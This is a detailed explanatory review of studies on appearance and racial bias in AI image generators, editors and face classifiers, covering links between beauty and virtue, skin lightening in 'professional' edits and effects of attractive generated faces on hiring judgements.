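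Mentioning ugliness made the people in the pictures older. Among the 16 pictures of arrogant people, the number of young adults fell from 11 to three and seniors rose from one to five. The most common age group changed for ten of the 13 words, usually to an older one. Words that had mostly produced people of average cleanliness now produced unclean people about half the time, but clothing stayed much the same. The opposite words, such as "humble" and "kind", produced almost only young adults, and none of them typically produced unclean people.

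The researchers conclude that the models associate ugliness with old white men. Their comparison supports "old" much better than "white". Only 14 of the 208 pictures from the first prompt showed people of colour, and mentioning ugliness changed this very little. The share of white people differed more between unkind and kind words, falling below half for several of the kind ones. The study didn't test the plain prompt "a person", so it can't show whether unkind words raised that share or kind words lowered it.

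One possible explanation, that the training data contains many white men, can't easily account for the difference between kind and unkind words, because it should affect both alike. The researchers also suggest that developers may have trained the models to avoid showing minorities in a bad light, which would leave white people to illustrate the vices. This is plausible for commercial chatbots but unlikely to be the full explanation. Fraser and colleagues had already found lighter skin for words such as "threatening" in 2022, and one of the two systems was Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that doesn't rewrite prompts.

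The researchers also asked the three chatbots to explain their pictures. The chatbots wrote at length about lighting and posture, and described wrinkles as traces of a hard life. In some answers, they attributed the result to the training data or to a separate image model. The researchers describe this as avoiding accountability, but a chatbot that passes a prompt to another model may have no record of how that model made the picture. Its explanation is therefore weak evidence about why the person looks old.

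### A list of beautiful and ugly features

Dinkar and colleagues tested a much longer list of words. They asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives to describe features such as a person's skin, nose, body and style. The list includes "beautiful" and "attractive", but most entries name a more specific quality.

| Feature | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | straight, petite | large, hooked, flat | broad, pointed |
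| Lips | full, plump | thin, cracked | narrow, broad |
| Hair | silky, thick | frizzy, limp | curly, straight |
| Body | toned, hourglass | chubby, bony | full-figured, stout |
| Age | youthful, ageless | old, elderly | young, senior |

The list therefore reflects GPT-4's own standard of beauty, which is rather inconsistent. Thin lips are classed as ugly but narrow lips as neutral, and "middle-aged" appears as both a negative and a neutral word. This makes the groups of prompts harder to compare.

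The researchers combined these words with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" to make 1,496 base prompts, such as "a charming man". Two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, each drew one picture from every base prompt and a second from a longer description written by a language model, making 5,984 pictures in total. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK, aged 20 to 35 and frequent users of social media, then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people rating each one.

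The raters placed 86.5 per cent of the pictures in the lighter half of a six-step scale of skin types, and 45.2 per cent in the lightest step. They judged 74 per cent of the people to be between 18 and 34. On a six-point scale, they rated 22 per cent of the pictures closer to "not safe for work", which covered nudity and sexualised images, than to "safe for work". The raters agreed fairly well on skin type (0.77 out of 1) and age (0.67), but less well on sexualisation (0.57).

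The first figure, 86.5 per cent, is how often the two models drew lighter skin across equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative prompts. It therefore includes pictures of men with hooked noses and women with frizzy hair, as well as pictures of beautiful people. The full word list even contains skin colours, from "pale white" to "black". The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the word "beautiful", which could be large, zero or negative.

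The breakdown by prompt type gives little evidence that praising a woman in the prompt lightens her skin in the image. Dinkar and colleagues report the lightest skin for women from neutral prompts. Women from positive prompts averaged about a quarter of a step darker, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. The neutral prompts also contain adjectives, which makes them an imperfect substitute for "a woman".

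### Are "ugly" people more sexualised?

Dinkar and colleagues also conclude that negative prompts consistently produced more sexualised pictures, regardless of gender, but their detailed comparisons support a narrower claim. The figures below are differences in average rating on the six-point scale.

| Person in the prompt | Negative minus neutral | Positive minus neutral | Negative minus positive |
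|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.44 | +0.58 | −0.14 |
| Woman | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Non-binary person | −0.01 | −0.19 | +0.18 |

Only three of these differences are statistically reliable. For men, both praise and criticism of their looks led to more sexualised pictures, so the cause may be that such words draw attention to the body. For women, only the negative words had a reliable effect. Negative and positive words did not differ reliably from each other for men or women.

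Negative words made no difference for non-binary people, whose pictures already scored about 0.4 points higher than those of men and women when the prompts were neutral. Non-binary people from negative prompts also looked younger than every other group except men from positive prompts. The researchers were rightly worried by the combination of youth and sexualisation, although the age difference was at most about half an age band.

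F-Lite's developers trained it on about 80 million pictures, all labelled safe for work. Even so, the sexualisation ratings for its images were not reliably lower than those for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Either the labels were unreliable or the raters had a stricter idea of what is safe for work.

The study had also predicted that the models would tend not to draw unflattering features, but the ratings don't show this as a general pattern. Positive, negative and neutral prompts matched their pictures about equally well overall, with the best matches for women from negative prompts. Some examples did fit the prediction, such as women with "narrow lips" who were drawn with fairly full ones. None of the pictures for "a man with a hooked nose" showed such a nose, and one showed a man with horns. Raters also found women from positive prompts more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women from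 neutral ones, perhaps because heavy retouching looked unnatural.

### Descriptions written by a language model

For the second set of pictures, three small language models expanded each prompt, and the researchers kept the most varied of the three sets of descriptions. Pictures made from these descriptions did not differ reliably from those made directly from the prompts on any of the eight questions, including those on skin tone, age and sexualisation. The researchers had expected the extra step to exaggerate beauty or ugliness.

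Long expansions made pictures less varied in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, but that study measured something different, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Suppose ten attempts at a direct prompt give seven young women and three older ones. If a language model instead writes one fixed description for each prompt, and seven in ten descriptions specify a young woman, the average age across many prompts stays the same, but each user sees less variety. Dinkar and colleagues made only one picture per prompt with each method and image model, so they couldn't have detected this loss of variety.

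### Attractive faces and good character

Most of the words ChatGPT associated with "ugly" were vices. People make a similar connection through what psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to assume that good-looking people are also more intelligent or trustworthy. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in image models. It uses the term "algorithmic lookism" for AI systems' systematic preferential treatment of people based on their looks.

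The researchers generated 26,400 faces, half with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white man or woman, and most added one of ten words: "attractive", "happy", "intelligent", "sociable", "trustworthy" or one of their opposites. They made 200 pictures for every combination, including those with no added word. They then cropped the pictures to the face so that clothes and background couldn't affect the result.

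To compare the faces, they used CLIP and ArcFace, a face-recognition model that likewise turns each picture into a list of numbers. For each trait, the researchers calculated:

lookism score = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

If "intelligent" faces are an average distance of 0.9 from the unattractive set and 0.7 from the attractive set, the score is +0.2, which means they resemble the attractive faces more. The researchers calculated the score separately for each combination of race and gender.

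Faces for the positive traits were closer to the attractive set, and those for the negative traits to the unattractive set. This held for both versions of Stable Diffusion and both measures of resemblance. Every result was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

The links are weaker than their consistency might suggest. In a second test, the researchers calculated how much more closely attractive faces correlated with positive traits than with negative ones. Measured with CLIP, the difference in Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 0.013 for white women to 0.084 for Asian women, which is small given that correlations run from −1 to 1. The very low p-values come partly from comparing every face in one set with every face in the other. Two sets of 200 faces give 40,000 pairs, but each face appears in 200 of them, so the pairs are not independent.

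Expression may also explain some of the resemblance. If "attractive" faces tend to smile, they will look more like "happy" faces, even if the model doesn't otherwise link beauty with virtue. But Doh and colleagues observed that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, unhappy women also looked older and less groomed than happy women, and wore no make-up. Positive words generally produced younger faces too, particularly for women, according to age-estimation software.

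Unlike the other audits, this one has a proper plain prompt for each group. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, faces from the plain prompt tended to resemble the unattractive set more than the attractive one. In version 3.5, women's faces from the plain prompt tended to resemble the attractive set more, but men's did so only when resemblance was measured with ArcFace. Adding the word "attractive" therefore has less room to change women's faces in the newer model. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) also examines attractiveness that nobody requested.

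Doh and colleagues suspect that stricter selection of training pictures caused the difference, because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 ranked pictures by aesthetic quality and filtered out explicit ones. The two versions also differ in size, design and captions, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

The study also didn't test whom the models draw for "an attractive person" when the prompt gives no race or gender. Even when a prompt names a race, the range of people can be narrow. "Asian" produced only faces that the researchers read as Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Nobody checked whether people would find the "attractive" faces attractive, so the scores depend only on what the models drew for that word.

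### Gender classifiers and "unattractive" women

Doh and colleagues then tested these faces on three programs that classify a face as male or female: InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

The programs recognised most men whatever trait the prompt named. DeepFace was right at least 98.5 per cent of the time and FairFace at least 99.7 per cent, while InsightFace ranged from 72.5 to 98.8 per cent. Accuracy for women depended much more on the trait, as InsightFace's results on the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 show.

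| Word added to the prompt | Correct for all women | Correct for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| Unattractive | 49.2% | 10.0% |
| Unhappy | 12.3% | 1.0% |

Adding "unattractive" to the prompt lowered the accuracy of gender classification by about 34 percentage points for women overall and 48.5 points for Black women. InsightFace classified nine in ten "unattractive" Black women as men. In pictures from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, it classified 53 per cent of them as women.

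Stable Diffusion may cause some of these errors by drawing unattractive women with features that most people would read as male. A classifier that labels such a face male describes the picture correctly but is marked wrong. FairFace's results suggest that this is not the main cause, because it recognised at least 88.7 per cent of the women as women for every negative prompt to Stable Diffusion 3.5. InsightFace and DeepFace may rely more on youth, make-up or a smile, but the study did not vary these one at a time.

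Doh and colleagues used only generated faces, so their results may also differ for photographs. In Xu's tests of preference models, a large bias on generated faces disappeared on real ones. A company that uses InsightFace or DeepFace to check the gender balance of AI-generated pictures could still count many older or sadder-looking women as men. An audit using these programs could conclude that "unattractive" produces more men, when much of the apparent increase came from the classifier.

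Neither Doh and colleagues nor Dinkar and colleagues tested current commercial systems such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The newest Stable Diffusion models they tested date from 2024. Results shifted between versions 2.1 and 3.5, so later models may not behave the same way.

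## Attractive faces when the prompt does not mention beauty

Even with a plain prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw women's faces that resembled the ones it drew for "attractive" women. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero et al., 2026) looked for a similar tendency in 27 image models released between 2022 and 2026, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney. None of the prompts mentioned beauty or appearance.

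### Generated faces compared with photographs

A typical prompt asked for a Nigerian female pharmacist or a German male cook, facing the camera with the whole face visible. The researchers combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and requested five pictures of each combination from every model. Further prompts left out the group, the sex or the occupation. This produced 51,300 faces, or 1,900 per model. The researchers compared them with 89,435 photographs of real people from six research collections.

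Three programs scored the faces for attractiveness. SCUT was trained on ratings that people in China gave to Asian and white faces, and MEBeauty on ratings of a multi-ethnic collection. CelebA was trained to label celebrity photographs as attractive or not, and the researchers used it only as a check because it wasn't built specifically to rate looks. All three clearly separated the "attractive" and "unattractive" faces that Doh and colleagues had generated, so they can detect such differences in AI-generated pictures.

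The programs use different scales, so the researchers report the gaps as Cohen's d:

d = (average for generated faces − average for photographs) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread of scores within the two groups. If photographs average 3.0 points, generated faces average 3.6 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, then d is 1.2. By convention, a d of 0.5 counts as a medium difference.

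Averaged across the 27 models, generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above photographs on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA. If the photographs' scores follow a bell curve, the average generated face scored higher than about 89 per cent of the photographs on SCUT and about 67 per cent on CelebA. On both SCUT and MEBeauty, faces from 24 of the 27 models scored reliably higher than the photographs.

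The size of the gap depends heavily on the photographs used for comparison. The table gives Cohen's d for four of the six collections and for all six together.

| Comparison photographs | SCUT | MEBeauty | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database and extensions | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| SCUT's own photographs | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty's own photographs | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |
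| All six collections | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The gap almost disappears against MEBeauty's photographs, perhaps because people who assemble a collection to study beauty include more good-looking faces. FairFace supplied more than three-quarters of the photographs, so the overall figures mostly describe the gap with FairFace. But poor snapshots can't fully explain the gap, because on SCUT it was largest for the Chicago database, which consists of standardised portraits.

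Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, by 0.85 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.60 on MEBeauty, but 23 per cent of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. For prompts that asked for a woman, 37 per cent did. MEBeauty may account for part of that increase, because it scored generated women almost a standard deviation higher than generated men, while SCUT scored the women slightly lower than the men. Faces from one image model, Playground 2.5, scored higher on average than the fashion models on both programs.

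### People and programs disagree about newer models

The automated scores suggest that the problem is getting smaller. Faces from Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro and xAI's Grok Image scored the same as photographs or lower, and the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs shrank with each new version.

To check the scores, the researchers asked 550 adults in the United States to rate 1,374 of the faces on a scale from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per face. The raters saw only an oval crop without hair, clothes or background. Photographs averaged 3.10 points. For all 23 image models with at least ten rated faces, the average was higher, ranging from 0.34 points higher for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 points higher for GPT Image 1.5.

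| Image model | Automated gap (average d) | Human gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Midjourney's human gap grew while its automated gap shrank, and the increase in the human gap between v6 and v8 is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI's human gap fell slightly, but the margins of error for its two versions overlap.

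The human ratings are the better guide to how attractive people find these faces. The programs' scores correlated only moderately with them, from 0.48 to 0.61, and SCUT fell just below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.50. Alvero and colleagues suggest that programs trained on photographs may fail to detect what makes newer generated faces appealing, though they didn't test this. Cropping may also contribute, because the programs scored looser crops that could include some hair. But for the correlations, the programs scored the same crops that people saw, so cropping can't explain all of the disagreement.

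A smaller experiment also found that people rate generated faces as more attractive than real ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) matched 32 generated white faces to 32 real ones on age range, eye and hair colour and facial structure. All had neutral expressions, and the researchers removed the hair and converted the pictures to greyscale. The 54 participants rated the generated faces 4.58 out of 7 on average and the real faces 3.55. The generated faces' advantage therefore doesn't depend on smiles, hairstyles or colourful lighting.

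Preference training may be one cause, since Mannering and colleagues found that people tend to choose pictures with attractive faces. The audit can't confirm this, because the image models also differ in training data, filtering and design.

### Which groups get the highest scores

The scores also varied with the race or nationality in the prompt. Averaged across all the image models and programs, "White" prompts produced the highest-scoring faces and "Nigerian" prompts the lowest. SCUT ranked White faces first and MEBeauty ranked Korean faces first, but all three programs ranked Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last.

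This agreement is notable because the programs learned from different photographs and often score individual faces differently. White faces scored higher than Black faces on both SCUT and MEBeauty in all 27 image models, and 46 of these 54 comparisons remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. All 54 comparisons between White and Nigerian faces also remained significant.

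Naming a specific nationality in the prompt sometimes lowered the score further. Faces from "Mexican" prompts scored below those from "Hispanic/Latino" prompts, and Indian faces scored below South Asian ones, but Korean faces scored above East Asian ones.

An image model can become less flattering overall while the gap between racial groups widens. On SCUT, faces from the first version of FLUX scored 1.28 standard deviations above photographs, compared with 0.71 for FLUX.2. But the difference between White and Black faces grew from 0.50 to 1.09 points on SCUT's five-point scale.

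These results could simply mean that the programs favour White faces. To check, Alvero and colleagues compared the difference between White and Black faces in photographs with the difference in generated pictures. The figures are in each program's own units.

| Program | White–Black gap in photographs | White–Black gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
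| CelebA | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A program that gave every White face the same bonus would show equal gaps in both columns. The researchers then calculated how much each group gained from being generated:

extra gain for White faces = (generated White − photographed White) − (generated Black − photographed Black)

A fixed bonus for White faces cancels out because it appears in both terms of the first bracket. The extra gain was still 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT, 0.69 on MEBeauty and 0.45 on CelebA.

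On a common scale, both checks are the same calculation in a different order, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is strong evidence against a fixed bonus, but it can't rule out a program that responds more to the same improvement, such as smoother skin, when the face is White. Human raters found generated faces more attractive than photographs in all six broad racial groups, but this doesn't show whether the groups gained equally.

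After the researchers adjusted for age, skin lightness, body fat, blur and 38 other features, including hair and make-up, the gap between White and Black faces was still 77 per cent of its original size on SCUT and 99 per cent on MEBeauty. It vanished on CelebA, but the same program supplied both the attractiveness score and the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed the difference it was meant to explain. Alvero and colleagues think the models attach beauty to social categories, not just to isolated features. The results fit that view, although features they did not adjust for could also play a part.

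### Are generated faces attractive because they are average?

One rival explanation is that an image model learns from a vast number of faces, so it might draw something close to their average, which people would find attractive. This wouldn't require anyone to have preferred a particular look. Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, digitised samples of male and female faces and blended them mathematically. Adults found the blends more attractive than almost all the individual faces, and adding more faces made the blends more attractive. *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness* (1996) used a computer program to move faces towards or away from the average. Faces became more attractive as they approached the average, and caricatures were not attractive.

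Generated faces appear to be somewhat more average than real ones. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and calculated each face's distance from the average real face of the same race and gender. Faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator, and from Adobe Firefly were both roughly half a standard deviation closer to that average than real faces were. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found a similar result using face-recognition networks.

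But people don't always perceive this. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people how much each face would stand out in a crowd. They rated Firefly's faces slightly more distinctive than real ones, with averages of 3.18 and 3.05 on a five-point scale.

StyleGAN2 offers a rough test of how much averageness could explain the attractiveness of newer models' faces. Its faces were about as average as Firefly's, so if averageness were the main cause, they should also be about as attractive as those from newer models. Alvero and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's faces scored only 0.45 standard deviations above FFHQ, its training photographs, on SCUT and 0.39 on MEBeauty. The 27 newer models scored 1.25 and 0.87 above the same photographs. Averageness might therefore explain a third to a half of the newer models'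 lead over FFHQ, but probably not most of it. The test used only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and the 27 models did not include Firefly. On CelebA, StyleGAN2's faces scored higher than those from the newer models.

The attractiveness scores of generated faces varied more than those of photographs, with 1.53 times the variance on SCUT and 2.79 times on MEBeauty. One might also expect the opposite if generated faces clustered around an average. Some of the extra variance comes from pooling 27 models with different averages. By a rough calculation from those averages, pooling explains about two-thirds of it on SCUT, but only about a third on MEBeauty.

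The racial differences are even harder to explain by averaging. According to *Locating attractiveness in the face space*, a face is more attractive when it is close to an average only if that average is for its own group. Averaging should then make faces from every group more attractive by about the same amount, unless image models average White faces more than others. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* reports that one research team suspected that StyleGAN2 did this because its training pictures showed mostly White people.

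Evidence from Stable Diffusion XL makes it less likely that averaging favours White faces. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki compared 1,000 pictures of each of six racial groups. White faces resembled one another least and Middle Eastern faces most. Yet the model's White faces outscored its Black faces by 0.57 points on SCUT, more than twice the gap in photographs. However, resembling one another is not quite the same as being close to the real average.

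Averaging and selection could also work together. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Trust Typical-Looking Faces Most* describes an experiment in which researchers blended 92 women's faces into a "typical" face and the 12 most attractive into an "attractive" one. If developers filter their training pictures for beauty, a model might similarly learn the average of the faces they kept. The faces it generates would then be typical of those pictures but more attractive than most people's.

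### How generated faces affect judgements of real people

In a second study, Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing attractive generated faces changes how people judge others. They asked 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Each profile included a face and written qualifications, but no name.

Participants first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups and showed them 20 more profiles. Twelve were of real test candidates and were identical for everyone. The other eight had the same written qualifications in every group, but depending on the group, their faces were ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or attractive AI-generated faces. The table shows how participants judged the twelve test candidates.

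| Faces on the other eight profiles | Advanced to interview | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen the generated faces advanced the same real candidates to an interview about five percentage points less often. The evidence is moderate for interviews (p = 0.037) and hireability (p = 0.042), and stronger for trustworthiness (p = 0.007). The researchers' planned statistical model for the interview decisions didn't give a stable estimate, so they used a different one and reported the change.

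Participants rated profiles with generated faces slightly higher than those with ordinary photographs, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 points for trustworthiness. The profiles with generated faces also had a higher interview rate, 84.8 against 82.5 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance. These results make it less likely that participants simply disliked artificial-looking faces and became suspicious of everyone.

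A contrast effect is a natural explanation for the drop, because ordinary faces may look plainer after very attractive ones. In the earlier rating study, the generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the ordinary photographs 2.99. But the drop was no larger immediately after a generated face, and it did not grow as participants saw more generated faces. The two sets of faces also differed in racial mix and in how polished they looked.

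The retouched group doesn't settle the cause. Smoothing and brightening the skin raised SCUT scores by only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so the retouching may have been too slight to produce a contrast. A group that saw equally attractive photographs of real people would have shown whether it matters that the faces were AI-generated.

The experiment covered one job and a single session, and all the participants lived in the United States. People elsewhere may only partly share their taste. The researchers also chose generated faces that people had found especially attractive. These faces had an average rating of 5.75, compared with 5.16 for GPT Image 1.5, the highest-rated model, and 3.47 for Nano Banana Pro. Ordinary output from most image models would probably have a smaller effect.

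Generated pictures can also influence beliefs unrelated to attractiveness. AlDahoul and colleagues ran four experiments in which participants in the United States looked at six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage. In one experiment, participants saw accountants, mathematicians or tailors and estimated what share of people in that job in the United States are men. Some saw six men from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw three men and three women from a version that the researchers had modified to show more variety. In the other experiments, participants estimated the share of people in a profession who are White, of Middle Eastern men who have beards, and of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings.

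For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. In all four experiments, people gave lower estimates than this group after seeing the varied pictures. They gave higher estimates after seeing the uniform pictures in three experiments, but the pictures of all-White professionals had no reliable effect. Describing the pictures as AI-generated rather than as an artist's work made no detectable difference, so such a label may do little to prevent the influence.

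AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is not always more accurate. For example, pictures of accountants split evenly between men and women could move people's estimates away from the actual share of accountants who are men. Participants also gave their estimates right after describing the gender, race, beard or head covering in each picture, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

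The all-male sets in the gender experiment were typical of the model's output in gender, but not in race. When Stable Diffusion XL made 10,000 pictures of each profession, about 91 per cent of accountants, 96 per cent of mathematicians and 99 per cent of tailors were men. At those rates, six random pictures would all show men about 56, 77 and 97 per cent of the time. But each of the six men belonged to a different racial group, whereas about 81 per cent of the model's accountants were White and almost none were Asian. The set of White chefs was also unusual. Only 61 per cent of the model's chefs were White, so six random pictures would all show White chefs about 5 per cent of the time. Three of the six chefs were also women, whom the model almost never drew as chefs.

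## What "professional" does to faces, hair and writing

The word "professional" suggests certain clothes but doesn't specify which. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the rewriter gave an engineer "professional attire" and suggested either a lab coat or a suit jacket.

People also use the word to change something they already have, such as a photo of themselves or a draft email. They can then compare the result with the original and see what else has changed.

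### A photo for LinkedIn

In July 2023, Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian American and recent MIT graduate, uploaded a photo of herself in a red MIT sweatshirt to the image tool Playground AI. According to Business Insider, her prompt was "Give the girl from the original photo a professional linkedin profile photo." The new picture was almost identical but gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. She said this made her look Caucasian, according to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* She told Michigan Public (2023) that it had also removed the yellow undertones from her skin.

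Playground's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied that the tool couldn't preserve a person's face while changing the style or setting. If so, the model had to invent part of her face, using the prompt and its defaults. When the Globe sent him questions, Doshi asked whether rolling a die once and getting a 1 should lead someone to conclude that the die is biased.

Doshi had a point. One picture proves that the tool can make this change, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Many people were making LinkedIn photos with AI at the time, and startling results spread much further than dull ones. If a tool changed the apparent race of only one user in 100, 10,000 users would still produce 100 cases like Wang's.

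The case is even weaker evidence about the effect of the word "professional", because a fair test would also run the same photo and prompt without that word. Wang herself thought the result might be a blip, or that the model might have learned from professional photos that mostly showed white people.

### How people judge professional hair

A model could learn a narrow idea of "professional" from people who already hold one. In *The Natural Hair Bias in Job Recruitment* (2020), the management researchers Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette asked people to act as recruiters and rate Black and white women applying for jobs. They ran four studies with sample Facebook and LinkedIn profiles, according to Michigan State University. The studies had 480 participants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bias Against Black Women’s Hair May Hurt Job Hunt, Study Finds* (2020).

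*Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that participants rated Black women with natural hairstyles, such as afros, braids or twists, as less professional and less competent than Black women with straightened hair, and recommended them for interviews less often. Participants also rated them lower than white women with curly or straight hair, so a general dislike of curls is unlikely to explain the result. The article also describes an experiment in which participants who saw a Black candidate with straight hair rated her as more professional than those who saw the same candidate with natural hair.

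The penalty appeared for a job in consulting but not for one at an advertising agency. Koval and Rosette suggest that advertising has looser dress norms. What counts as professional therefore depends on the industry, which a prompt for "a professional photo" doesn't specify. Three of the studies drew their participants from the general population, according to The Hill, so they are better evidence of how ordinary people use the word "professional" than of how experienced recruiters choose.

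### Skin and race in edited portraits

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested on a larger scale whether editing a portrait changes the person in it. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each of three downloadable editing models applied 20 instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

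Two image-reading models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each edited portrait with the original. They rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the edited portraits, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54 per cent for those of East Asian people and 44 per cent for those of White people.

The judges also scored changes in apparent race from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The table shows how often they gave a 3 or higher, which meant at least an ambiguous change.

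| Person in the original portrait | Average of the three editors | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
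| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Each row covers only 12 people, so the order of the upper rows means little, but the contrast with the White portraits is large for all three editors. In one example, an editor instructed to show a Black woman as a senior executive lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture. An Indian man shown as a medical specialist came out with lighter skin and a narrower nose.

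Some of the skin lightening may come from brighter, more formal lighting, which would help explain why many White portraits were lightened too. Pale skin also has less room to lighten. But lighting wouldn't explain why noses became narrower.

To check the automated scores, 30 people rated a sample of 500 edited pictures, with three people per picture. Their ratings also showed that the change in skin tone differed by race (p < 0.001), but they saw only about a third as much lightening overall. On a scale where 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lighter skin, their averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 for the automated scores on the same pictures. For changes in race, the two sets of averages were close.

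The figure of 62 to 71 per cent for skin lightening is probably too high because of how the researchers combined the two models' scores. When the scores differed by one step, the researchers rounded the average up. A picture counted as lighter if one score indicated no change and the other slightly lighter skin, but as unchanged if the scores indicated no change and slightly darker skin. The human ratings still support the finding that the change in skin tone differs between racial groups.

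The study can't show what effect the word "professional" has. Its instructions named roles and situations, such as a politician, a kindergarten teacher, a wheelchair user or the same person thirty years older. Only four of the 20 included "professional" or "professionalism", and they used it in different ways. One asked for an executive who conveyed professionalism through formal business clothes, another for a housekeeper who looked "practical and professional", and the other two for a professional athlete and a professional fashion model.

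The drift towards lighter skin also appeared with instructions about disability, ageing and poverty. This suggests that the editors tend to lighten skin in general, so the word "professional" may add little. A direct test would give the editors the same portraits and ask for "a LinkedIn profile photo" and, separately, "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". The result could differ between models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which tested image generators on hospital jobs, found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected the gender of the people in FLUX.1-dev's pictures but made almost no difference in Qwen-Image's.

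### Describing the face before editing it

Seo and colleagues also tried starting the instruction with a description of the person. A language model used the original portrait to write a sentence listing visible features the editor should keep, such as "deep brown skin with warm undertones", full lips and dark micro-braided hair. The sentence didn't name a race.

With these descriptions, FLUX.2-dev's race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These reductions can't be averages over all the pictures. They average about 0.87 points across the seven groups, but the editor's average score started at 1.62 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. Perhaps the figures cover only pictures in which the person's race had visibly changed. Human raters also saw less change when the instruction included a description,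 so the method probably helps, but it's unclear how much.

Adding the description also made the edits less successful, by an average of 0.43 points out of 5. And it shifts work onto the people whose faces the editors change most, since a white user can leave the description out and lose almost nothing. Seo and colleagues conclude that editors should keep a person's features by default.

### Hairstyles and business clothes

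Models that read images can also judge who looks professional, but the evidence on hair is thin. For *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me* (2025), the psychologist janicejnice used ChatGPT to make four pictures of a Black woman and four of a white woman, each with a different hairstyle. Three AI tools then assessed the pictures, and all three rated the Black woman most professional with straight hair. But Claude also rated her braids positively, and a very short afro got the highest rating for intelligence. Claude rated the white woman's pixie cut and bob above her long curls.

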